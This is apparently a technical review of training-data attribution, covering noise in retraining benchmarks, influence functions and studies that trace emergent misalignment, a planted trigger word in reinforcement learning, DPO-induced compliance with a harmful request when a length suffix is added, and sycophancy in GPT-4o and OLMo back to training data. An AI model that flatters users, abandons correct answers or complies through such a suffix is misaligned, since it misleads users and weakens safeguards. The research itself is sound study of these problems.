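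The CIFAR-10 classifiers start from random weights, while the two language models start from pretrained ones, which probably explains much of the difference in noise. This difference means that scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. With five seeds per subset, an observed correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.52 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.41 on QNLI. Two methods tested on the same retrained models are easier to compare, since the noise shrinks both correlations by the same factor.

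### Removing the noise from the score

Using more seeds per subset reduces the attenuation, but with a fixed number of training runs it leaves fewer subsets, which makes the correlation less certain. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it. They train R ≥ 2 models on each subset, then average the variance within each subset over all subsets to get σ²(seed). They subtract σ²(seed)/R from the variance of the subset averages and use the result to compute the correlation.

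Suppose researchers train two models per subset. The variance between models trained on the same subset is 4, and the variance of the subset averages is 3. Noise contributes 4/2 = 2 of that 3, and the data contributes the remaining 1. If the observed correlation is 0.40, the corrected correlation is 0.40 × √(3/1), or about 0.69.

With the best choice of R, Vary and colleagues' bound on the error of the uncorrected score shrinks with the cube root of the number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs. The correction makes the bound shrink with the square root instead, so halving it takes four times as many. On CIFAR-10, two seeds with the correction left much less bias than 20 seeds without it. Researchers can also add the noise back to compare their results with older benchmarks. Two seeds per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-seed score as accurately as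 before, with two to five times fewer runs.

A second correction is useful because a rank correlation computed from a few subsets tends to be too close to zero. Averaging over thousands of test items does not remove this bias, since it is present in all of them. With the correction, Vary and colleagues got as accurate a score from 32 subsets as the ordinary calculation gave from 96.

The attribution scores are noisy too, because a method usually computes them from one trained model. Averaging the scores from several models raises the LDS, and the same kind of formula predicts the size of the increase.

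Even with these corrections, an LDS of 1 would mean that a method perfectly ranks large random removals by their average effects. It would be little evidence of how well the method predicts the effect of deleting one example.

### Why single examples are harder

The noise-to-signal ratio for random halves also gives a rough estimate of how noisy a single deletion is. Suppose that the effects of the examples simply add up and that they average zero. If a subset keeps each example with probability a, then an example with effect e adds e² × a(1 − a) to the variance between subsets. With N examples and a typical squared effect of e²,

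σ²(data) = N × a(1 − a) × e².

The noise variance is λ times as large:

σ²(seed) = λ × N × a(1 − a) × e².

Vary and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models on random halves of 50,000 images, so the noise variance is 3.43 × 50,000 × 0.25, or about 43,000, times the typical squared effect of one image. The standard deviation between runs is therefore about 207 times the typical effect. The last column below uses the earlier standard for detecting an effect and assumes independent seeds.

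| Dataset | Training examples | Noise relative to a typical effect | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 207 times | 670,000 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 49 times | 37,000 |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 21 times | 7,100 |

Random halves of the training set are easier to study because removing 25,000 images at once produces a much larger change than removing one. The individual effects partly cancel, but their sum still varies by about 112 times the typical effect of a single image.

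These figures are rough. All the subsets are the same size, so an effect shared by every example would not show up as a difference between subsets, and the typical effect could be larger than the calculation implies. But deleting one example from the full data often has less effect than deleting it from half the data, because more of its near-duplicates remain. The WikiText-2 ratio also leaves out noise that shifts all subsets equally, since Vary and colleagues used the same seeds for every subset there and removed each seed's average.

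Retraining may still detect the effect of an unusual example. If one CIFAR-10 image has 50 times the typical effect, the noise is only about four times that effect, and around 270 runs with the image and 270 without it would be enough to detect it. Using the same seeds in both sets of runs may reduce that number.

### The dispute over influence functions

Researchers tested single deletions well before they had these estimates of the noise. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence function estimates with the results of retraining and found that the influence estimates were often wrong for deeper networks. Many researchers took this as evidence that the method did not work outside simple models.

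In their 2022 reply, *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues agreed that influence functions match leave-one-out retraining poorly in neural networks, but argued that they often approximate the proximal Bregman response function well. This function describes how the weights of an already trained model change when one example is given less importance, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving the weights far. The result is roughly the same model with the example's contribution weakened.

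On this account, influence functions estimate the effect of adjusting an existing model, which none of the definitions based on retraining describes. These estimates can still help find mislabeled or unusually important examples. However, a claim that a chatbot would have been less sycophantic without certain data is about a different training run, and weakening the data's contribution to the finished model may not reproduce the result of that run.

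A benchmark by Deng and colleagues reproduced the contrast between simple and complex models. They took 5,000 handwritten digits and trained 5,000 models, each without one of those digits, first with logistic regression and then with a small neural network. Influence functions predicted the changes well for logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. No method did well on the neural network, but the test used only one run per omission. If the noise was even 20 times the typical effect, as in the least noisy of the three settings above, and the runs did not share it, a perfect method would have had a correlation of only about 0.05, too low for the test to distinguish good methods from useless ones.

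Averaging over more seeds can show whether a low correlation comes only from noise or also from the method estimating the wrong quantity. In the first case the correlation should keep rising toward 1, and in the second it should level off below that. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' test on the concrete-strength network, the correlation approached 0.9, which suggests that most of the apparent failure there was due to noise.

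That test used unrolled differentiation, so it supports influence functions only indirectly. The two methods agreed closely on the same dataset late in training, but the network was tiny and trained on about 1,000 records. The 2020 result may still hold for larger networks, for reasons unrelated to noise.

### Single deletions in language models

The 2,550 runs in *LoRIF* are the most direct test so far of average single-example effects in a language model. *LoRIF* turned off dropout, which removed one source of noise, and averaged the attribution scores over the 50 models trained on the full data.

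The correlations reported earlier have narrow 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.38 to 0.41 for LoRIF's method and 0.35 to 0.38 for LoGRA, an older method that also uses compressed gradients. But these intervals account only for the choice of test passages. A different set of 50 deletions or 50 seeds could have changed the results by more.

Researchers could separate errors in the method from the noise left after 50 seeds by splitting the seeds into two groups of 25, averaging the measured effects within each group, and correlating the two sets of averages. If that correlation were 0.6, for example, a perfect method would score about 0.87 with all 50 seeds. LoRIF's score, corrected for this noise, would be 0.46, so most of its shortfall would come from the method.

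Predictions for a single run can be much better. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, trained GPT-2 on 512 short passages, then repeated the run 50 times with one passage missing and everything else fixed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss on 64 other passages was 0.833 for MAGIC and 0.845 for a method that follows each step of the run and accounts for the update rule of the optimizer, AdamW.

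Those scores concern the single-run effect, so despite the much higher correlation, the methods may not predict average effects equally well. The run was also unusually short, with 16 weight updates and one use of each passage, whereas the runs in *LoRIF* had 384 updates and used each passage three times. A small change therefore had little time to grow. Liu and colleagues also used high-precision arithmetic because the changes in loss were so small. Their result is good evidence that the effects of single deletions can be predictable in a brief fine-tuning run, but weak evidence about the full training of a chatbot.

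Memory is another obstacle for these methods. In the same benchmark, MAGIC and the most exact version of the AdamW method both exceeded the resource limits on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

### Benchmarks that remove groups of data

Most tests on language models still remove many examples at once. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared four methods' predictions with the results of 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98. SOURCE, Bae and colleagues' method of dividing training into segments, scored 0.39. EK-FAC, an influence function with a simplified Hessian, scored 0.26, and TrackStar, which also compresses the gradients, scored 0.18.

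As one would expect, the methods that follow training more closely did better. But the size of MAGIC's lead depends on how the benchmark handles randomness in retraining. Vary and colleagues note that Quirke and colleagues' software reuses each retraining seed for all subsets. As in Ilyas and Engstrom's own test, this favors MAGIC over methods that aim to predict the average result across seeds.

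MAGIC also needs a separate pass back through training for each test item. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses fewer passes by combining test items. It reports that 50 passes gave 39 percent of MAGIC's LDS on a small language model trained on simple stories, and 37 percent on CIFAR-10.

*LoRIF* covers a wider range of methods on GPT2-small, with about 233,000 passages of training text:

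| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 |
| LoRIF | 0.34 |
| LoGRA | 0.31 |
| TrackStar | 0.26 |
| Similarity of gradients | 0.06 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 |

In the last row, passages that the model represented similarly to the test passage were hardly better than random passages at predicting the effect of retraining. This is a reason to doubt that searching the data for similar text will find the source of a behavior. The best method in the table was also by far the slowest, taking 20 hours to score all the test passages, compared with under five minutes for LoRIF.

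Random removals show whether a method gets the overall pattern right, but a developer would delete the highest-ranked examples. *LoRIF* tested this too. For each of ten test passages, it deleted the 128 training passages with the highest scores, about one in 1,800, and retrained with three paired seeds. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well, rose by 0.87 on average. Deleting the 128 lowest-ranked passages reduced it by 0.07. The method had clearly found passages that mattered as a group, with a tiny fraction of the runs needed to test them one by one. Deleting the passages that LoGRA ranked highest raised perplexity by 0.90, so the test did not show which method was better.

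Repeatedly retraining the largest models takes too much compute, so for models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, *LoRIF* uses a substitute called the tail-patch score. It is computed by training the finished model for one more step on the highest-ranked examples and checking whether the target answer becomes more probable. This tests the effect of adding the examples at the end of training. An example that the model had already learned from might have little further effect, even if leaving it out from the start would have changed the model considerably.

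Other benchmarks measure how useful attribution is for practical tasks. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) tested methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of facts. No method was best on all three tasks, simpler techniques were sometimes competitive, and the results depended on the details of each test. Bae and colleagues caution that it is often unclear how success at such tasks relates to predicting the results of retraining. For example, a filter can find most of the toxic examples in a dataset by recognizing toxic language, without any information about which of them changed the model.

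## Behaviors traced to identifiable training examples

To check whether a method has found the examples that changed a model, researchers can delete the ones it ranks highest, retrain, and measure the behavior again. With enough seeds, this filter-and-retrain test estimates the average effect of a whole group G of examples:

E[f(D, s)] − E[f(D∖G, s)].

Deleting thousands of examples also shortens training, which may change the behavior regardless of what the examples contain. A good test therefore includes runs that leave out a random group of the same size. If removing the chosen group has no more effect than removing a random one, the ranking is of little use for changing the behavior.

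### Bad advice and general misalignment

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied this test to emergent misalignment, in which a model's narrow fault spreads to unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, such as "If you were ruler of the world, what would you do?", ten times each and had another language model grade the answers from 0 to 9. The misalignment rate, the share of answers graded below 3, rose from under 5 percent before fine-tuning to about 45 percent after.

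Because a rate has no usable derivative, they used a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of sampled answers instead. Each answer's weight depended on how far its grade was from the average grade for that question. They ranked the training examples with an influence function (EK-FAC), deleted a fifth of them, and retrained with 12 seeds (four sets of starting LoRA weights, each with three data orders). For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

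| Fifth of the data removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Nearly 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

These are average effects of groups of examples, with OLMo 3 7B as the fixed starting point. The 12 runs share only four sets of starting weights, so they may be less informative than 12 independent runs. Suppose the rate had a standard deviation of five points, mostly because of the starting weights. Without pairing, the difference between two rows of the table would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The five-point drop would be doubtful, but the gap of about 15 points between deleting the most and the least influential examples would still be clear. A gap in the same direction also appeared with bad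 advice about cars and about education.

Every example in this experiment was bad advice, which put WildGuard at a disadvantage, so Paulo and colleagues repeated it with half good and half bad advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 percent of the time, compared with 91.71 percent for the influence function. Yet deleting the influence function's highest-ranked examples left the models slightly less misaligned than deleting WildGuard's. WildGuard detected bad advice almost perfectly but was not the best predictor of how that advice would affect the model.

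One of the highest-ranked examples tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the lowest-ranked recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence.

Deleting the least influential fifth of the data raised misalignment by almost ten points. When Paulo and colleagues trained a model only on the least influential 5 percent, it still gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. Mild bad advice apparently makes an ordinary model worse, but makes a model trained on more extreme advice less misaligned than it would be with the extreme advice alone. Deleting the mild advice from the full dataset shows only the second effect.

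The ranking also depends on the model, so examples can be called especially corrupting only for a particular model. With a simpler score based on gradient similarity, rankings from two seeds of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice dataset, and some were negative for the other two datasets. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data using rankings from Qwen or Llama models, the misalignment rate generally changed less than when they used OLMo's own ranking.

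### Ranking examples by a model's activations

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, traces a behavior that nobody deliberately trained into OLMo 2 7B. It appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward, it still refused the plain request but usually complied if the user added "(no more than 50 words)".

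Xiao and Aranguri used activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. For each of 150 such prompts, they recorded the earlier model's average activations on the harmful answer and on the refusal, then took the difference. They averaged these differences to get their probe. For each training pair, they likewise subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference pointed in the probe's direction.

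They then retrained from the model just before DPO. Deleting the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, reduced harmful answers by 63 percent. This was more than deleting the same number of pairs ranked by a language-model judge or by an adaptation of the gradient method LESS, though both alternatives did better than the probe with the smallest deletion. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 percent. This measures the effect of the original labels relative to reversed ones, not the effect of including the pairs at all.

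Leaving out data from four of the 20 language models that had written the answers reduced the behavior by 84 percent. This removed every pair with an answer from any of the four, which would be about 37 percent of the data if the 20 models contributed equally, compared with 8 percent for the top 30,000 pairs. Which four models were left out also depended on the method used to rank the pairs. The 84 percent reduction therefore doesn't show that only these four sources could explain the behavior.

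Goodfire does not report how many training seeds it used. A 63 percent reduction is probably too large to be chance, but smaller differences between ranking methods could be due to chance. A single retrained model shows only the result of one run with the data deleted, so the average effect of the deletion remains uncertain.

The probe succeeded even though similar internal representations hardly predicted the effect of retraining in the LoRIF benchmark. One likely reason is that Xiao and Aranguri compared two answers to the same prompt, which cancels much of what the answers share, such as their topic. The method isn't reliable for every behavior. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, a probe failed to isolate the data behind sycophancy.

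*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combined activations with influence functions. It kept the inverse Hessian but replaced the loss on a particular answer with the strength of the model's activations in a direction associated with a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. The aim was to find examples that promote the trait in general, rather than those that merely share words with one test answer.

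One study fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty math. Deleting the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait score assigned by a language model. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model more "evil" than training on everything. For insecure code, the "evil" score was about 1 percent with the full dataset and about ten times as high with the selected subset.

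For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. A method that needs less compute, which compares the activations on each training answer with those on the model's own answer, also outperformed them on all four. This is evidence that selected groups of examples can raise or lower sycophancy. But half of each dataset was deliberately misaligned, so a method could do well largely by separating the misaligned examples from the rest.

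The rankings from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets, but filtering with either changed the "evil" trait. Quite different selections can therefore change a trait in the same direction, so a successful filter doesn't show that each selected example was scored correctly.

Without retraining, a match between data and behavior is weak evidence of cause. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found patterns of activity that made models misaligned when amplified. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most, many of which were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents never raised the misalignment rate above 4.58 percent, and often made the models incoherent. Fine-tuning on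 questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised it to as much as 10.83 percent. The experiments used one fixed seed, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the most closely matching text was not enough to reproduce the behavior.

### Deleting an example or changing what it teaches

Goodfire's swapped labels had a larger effect than deletion. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such interventions systematically in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence functions to select 2.5 percent of a model's instruction data, then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They kept the order of the data fixed across runs, so they measured something closer to a single-run effect than to an average over seeds.

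Their main experiments tested whether four models decline to answer unanswerable questions, but they also tested whether OLMo2-7B refuses harmful requests. The table gives scores on HarmBench, a safety test where higher scores are safer. Training on the unmodified data gave a score of 0.841. The influence function predicted that the selected examples would strengthen refusal.

| Change to the examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
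|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Answers rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the selected examples lowered the score less than deleting random ones did, and doubling the weight of the selected examples lowered the score when it should have raised it. Rewriting the selected examples lowered the score by 0.425, compared with 0.210 for rewriting random ones. About half of the drop would therefore have happened without attribution, because the new answers taught the model to comply.

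Deleting these examples has little effect on the model's refusals, so an investigator who tried only that would miss the effect of giving them different answers. But that effect doesn't show that the original answers produced the refusals. Other examples in a broad instruction dataset may teach the same thing, in which case deleting a small group changes little. Luo and colleagues note that in several recent studies of large language models, deleting or upweighting the selected examples often did little better than doing the same to randomly chosen ones.

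### A planted behavior in reinforcement learning

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution methods can trace a planted behavior to particular rollouts, the answers that a model samples and learns from in reinforcement learning. The software for the test is called BehaviorTrace.

Nautiyal trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten ordinary training examples introduced the association. During the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, about half of the rollouts could receive a bonus for containing QZXBT. Nautiyal then tested the model on 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz". In three runs with identical settings but different seeds, it gave the planted answer to 100%, 40% and 70% of them.

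The evidence that the rewarded rollouts caused the behavior comes from a closely matched earlier setup, in which the bonus continued throughout training. Removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the share of prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, an average of about 0.27. Removing equally many random rollouts didn't change the share on any seed. On the seed with the largest drop, about 65 percent of the prompts still produced QZXBT because the ten introductory examples had already taught the association, so the drops measure what the rewarded rollouts added to it.

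Attribution methods found the rewarded rollouts about as well as a control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, without using the behavior. The methods reached roughly 40 percent precision, compared with about 9 percent by chance.

The reason is that the training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt and learns from how their rewards differ. If four answers all receive a reward of 0, the group contributes no update. If one receives a bonus of 8 and the others 0, the average is 2 and the standard deviation about 3.46, so GRPO gives the rewarded answer a weight of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The bonuses therefore created large gradients in the steps where they occurred, and a method could find those steps without detecting anything about QZXBT. Within the steps that produced updates, every method performed at about chance level.

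Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts, using new answers generated by a saved copy of each model. By that point, between 82 and 93 percent of the answers contained QZXBT. Answers without it were unusual, so the model assigned them lower probabilities. Ranking answers by their average probability, a measure of fluency, identified those with QZXBT at least as well as any gradient method on the same answers.

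After adjusting for fluency, Nautiyal tested whether an answer's gradient pointed toward the planted behavior and how large the gradient was, the two remaining clues. The figures below give the chance that each clue ranks an answer with QZXBT above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Seed | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

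Someone who ran only seed 0 would conclude that size works and direction doesn't, and someone who ran only seed 1 would conclude the opposite. Even with the same trained seed 1 model, a new set of answers lowered the figure for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer distinguishable from guessing.

One of Nautiyal's results held on all three seeds: the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone pointed in the expected direction, provided the target came from real answers containing the word. Those few tokens have little weight in the gradient of a whole answer. Nautiyal suggests scoring short spans of text, but leaves open whether this would help with a behavior such as sycophancy, which may be spread over a whole response.

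Even a perfect ranking in this test would show only which answers contain the planted word, not how much any one rollout affected the model. Once early rewarded rollouts had taught the association, later ones might have added nothing. The poisoning test in *f-INE* has the same limitation.

### From a group to one of its members

In the career-advice experiment, the most influential fifth contained 1,180 examples and raised the misalignment rate by about five points, an average of 0.004 points per example. If the rate has a standard deviation of five points between runs, detecting an effect that small from one example would take about 22 million independent runs with the example and as many without it. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the true influence of any one example.

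Even when examples interact, the average of 0.004 points is exactly the members' mean Shapley value within the group, because with the rest of the dataset fixed, those values must add up to five points. Their leave-one-out effects could still all be zero, as they were for the duplicates X and Y.

A group can also have a much larger effect than its members' separate effects suggest. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, show how this happens in linear regression, where there is no training noise. For a line through the origin, deleting a set S of data points lowers the slope by

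Σ xᵢrᵢ (over the points in S) / Σ xᵢ² (over the points that remain),

where rᵢ is the vertical distance of point i from the original line, positive if the point is above it. Each deletion adds to the numerator and also shrinks the denominator, which magnifies the effect of the other deletions.

Take five points whose x² values add up to 12. Three of them each have an x² of 3 and an xr of 1. Deleting one lowers the slope by 1/9, or 0.11, but deleting all three lowers it by 3/3, or 1. A fourth point has an x² of 1 and an xr of 2, so deleting it alone lowers the slope by 2/11, or 0.18. It is the most influential single point in that direction, but it isn't in the most influential group of three. (The fifth point has an x² of 2 and an xr of −5, and deleting it raises the slope.)

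Ordinary influence functions miss this kind of interaction because they predict a group's effect on a test loss by adding up its members' influences (*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, 2019). *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that choosing a group by individual scores can fail even in simple linear regression, and that recomputing the scores after each deletion helps. In the example above, however, recomputing would still choose the fourth point first, so it would never find the best group of three. Individual scores can also be a poor guide to which data to keep. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), small image classifiers trained on the individually highest-scoring images had a higher test loss, averaged over five seeds, than classifiers trained on random images.

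A ranking can still provide evidence about a typical example in a group. Paulo and colleagues sorted the career advice into ten equal bins by influence and trained on each bin separately. The most influential bin produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than random examples did, and the least influential bin produced one about 20 points lower. An example from the top bin is therefore more likely to contribute to misalignment than one from the bottom. But each bin contains 590 examples, and the result would look the same if a minority of them caused most of the misalignment.

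To look for such a minority, an investigator can split the group in half and retrain without each half. If the whole group adds five points and runs vary by five, detecting its effect takes about 16 independent runs with the group and 16 without it. Detecting a half that adds 2.5 points takes about 63 runs of each kind, and a quarter that adds 1.25 points takes about 250. The search is practical when a few examples cause most of the effect, because one half then keeps nearly all of it after each split. When thousands of examples share the effect, each subset's contribution soon becomes too small to detect.

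Sometimes deleting either half of a group of training examples doesn't change the rate of the behavior, but deleting both halves lowers it. The investigator can then start from the data without the group and add back one half at a time. If each half restores the behavior, either was sufficient, and there may be no single example whose deletion would have prevented it.

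## Which data produced sycophancy

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory about the user, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

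If that is right, undoing any one change might have prevented much of the problem, and the changes' leave-one-out effects could add up to more than the total effect. But OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no retraining that isolates a cause. The tests of individual changes can't rule out that one change alone made the model sycophantic, because no deployment test tracked sycophancy. Withdrawing the update doesn't isolate a cause either, because it reversed all the changes at once. To separate the effects of the three changes named above, OpenAI would have to train all eight combinations of them, with several seeds each.

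Outsiders can't do this for GPT-4o, but they can do something similar for open models whose developers publish the training data and the model saved after each training stage.

### Neutral pairs that raised sycophancy

After pretraining, the developers of OLMo 3 7B trained it with instruction tuning on example conversations, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs of accepted and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Blank and colleagues measured how often the model abandons a right answer when challenged. The rate was 12.5 percent after instruction tuning, 31.6 percent after DPO and 33.0 percent after reinforcement learning.

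Deleting the whole DPO dataset would leave the instruction-tuned model, so the dataset's effect is the 19-point rise. Only the DPO model's score in this comparison would vary if DPO training were repeated.

The pairs contain no obvious sycophancy. Only 4 percent are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In those 11, the assistant never wrongly gives in. Blank and colleagues also had a language model grade how far each answer endorsed the user's view, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.501 for accepted answers and 0.511 for rejected ones. When the user held a false view and only one of the two answers endorsed it, that answer was accepted just 10.6 percent of the time. From content alone, one would expect these pairs to make the model better at correcting its users.

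Most of the pairs come from two sources, which supplied about 125,000 each. In one, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected answer. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained new models on each source alone and on the Qwen pairs with the accepted and rejected answers swapped.

| Preference data | Sycophancy rate |
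|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| Full dataset | 31.6% |
| Qwen pairs only | 38.1% |
| Qwen pairs, swapped | 0.6% |
| GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |

(The paper's main text gives 35 percent for the Qwen pairs, but its detailed results give 38.1.)

The GPT-judged pairs raise the sycophancy rate by 8.6 points when they are the only preference data, but lower it by 6.5 when added to the Qwen pairs. A developer deciding whether to delete the GPT-judged pairs from the full dataset needs the second figure. If we ignore the 10,000 remaining pairs, the Shapley values, which average the two cases, are about 1 point for the GPT-judged pairs and 18 for the Qwen pairs.

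Blank and colleagues' claim about the training recipe needs an average effect over seeds, but they report no repeated seeds, and their error bars cover only the choice of questions. Their other experiments partly make up for the missing repeats. They trained models on random subsets of the Qwen pairs:

| Qwen pairs used | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
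| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All 125,000 | 38.1% |

These rates stay within about three points of a straight line. Such a steady rise would be unlikely if the seed alone could move the rate by ten points. The 19-point increase and the fall to 0.6 percent are therefore probably not due to the seed. The 6.5-point reduction from adding the GPT-judged pairs is less certain, because it comes from comparing two single runs.

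The result also holds for a second model. Tülu 3 8B's own preference training lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4 to 7.0 percent. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write new answers, preference training raised the rate to 27.0 percent. So preference training doesn't always increase sycophancy, and the new answers caused the increase here rather than the prompts.

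### What the student learns from its teachers

How can answers that contain no sycophancy make a model sycophantic? Blank and colleagues' explanation starts from the mathematics of DPO. The method acts as if each answer y had a reward of

β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β is a constant. If one teacher wrote all the accepted answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the two teachers' probabilities for y. The student therefore learns what distinguishes one teacher from the other. That may include how readily each gives way to a challenge, even if no prompt contains a challenge.

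Qwen3-32B gives in to the user 13.6 percent of the time, while Qwen3-0.6B does so 0.6 percent of the time. Blank and colleagues trained student models on answers from 15 pairs of teacher models. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the two teachers in each pair gave in accounted for 76 percent of the variance in the students' rates.

A student can end up far more sycophantic than either teacher. Qwen3-14B gives way 5.3 percent of the time, but a student trained to prefer its answers to Qwen3-0.6B's gave way 36.5 percent of the time. Conversely, OLMo-2-7B gives way 46.4 percent of the time, but a student trained to prefer its answers to OLMo-2-32B's gave way only 17.9 percent of the time.

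However, the more sycophantic teacher is usually also larger and more capable, so the student may be responding to the difference in quality. In two pairs of teachers, the smaller model is the more sycophantic, which helps to separate these explanations.

| Accepted answers from | Rejected answers from | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
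| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |

With the OLMo teachers, the student is more sycophantic when the accepted answers come from the more sycophantic teacher, as Blank and colleagues' explanation predicts. With the Qwen teachers, the student is 18 points more sycophantic when the accepted answers come from the more capable teacher. The two Qwen teachers have similar rates of sycophancy, so something other than the teachers' sycophancy seems to matter too.

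Besides changing sycophancy, swapping the Qwen pairs lowered the trained model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58 to 39 percent, largely because the model often failed to name an option within the length limit. The experiments are strong evidence that these pairs produced the sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the teachers' own sycophancy passed to the student.

The training method matters as well. Ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted answers, without the rejected ones, raised the rate by only about 9 points. Six other methods that use both kinds of answer raised it at least as much as DPO did. "This data produced sycophancy" is therefore a claim about the data when used with a particular training method.

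### A large effect without an important example

Blank and colleagues then tried to find the pairs responsible. They removed up to 60,000 of the pairs that Goodfire's probe ranked highest, but sycophancy did not fall. They also tried logit-linear selection, which scores a pair by how much an instruction to yield to pressure shifts a model toward the accepted answer over the rejected one. With OLMo's usual settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs produced about the same rate of sycophancy as training on 25,000 random ones. Removing the high-scoring pairs didn't reduce sycophancy either.

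The probe had worked on another behavior, and logit-linear selection raised sycophancy when Blank and colleagues applied it to a different preference dataset. These successes make it less likely that the search of the Qwen pairs failed because the methods were bad. The failure is therefore some evidence that no small group of those pairs accounts for most of the effect.

The results from random subsets are a little more evidence against a handful of pairs causing all the sycophancy. If ten pairs were responsible, a random 10,000 of the 125,000 would usually contain one or none of them, and the rate of sycophancy would vary sharply from subset to subset. Only the failed searches are evidence against a thousand pairs being responsible. A random 50,000 would nearly always contain between 370 and 430 of those thousand, so the rate could rise as smoothly as it did.

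Together, the 125,000 Qwen pairs raise the rate by 25.6 points, so their average Shapley value is about 0.0002 points. If the effect is spread over the pairs, detecting a typical pair's contribution would take more than a billion runs with the pair and as many without it, even if the rate varied by only two points between runs.

Each Qwen pair is a weak cause on its own, mostly because there are so many pairs and partly because their effects overlap. The first 75,000 pairs add 18.6 points and the other 50,000 add 7.0. Those 50,000 would add about 12 points if every pair contributed equally, and nothing if they were fully redundant with the first 75,000.

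Still, the dataset is a cause in a straightforward sense, because the rate is 19 points lower without it. This can be true even if no single example has a noticeable effect, just as traffic can cause a city's smog even though removing any one car would make no measurable difference. The claim that a particular example produced sycophancy may therefore be false, or at least untestable, for every example in a dataset that did produce it.

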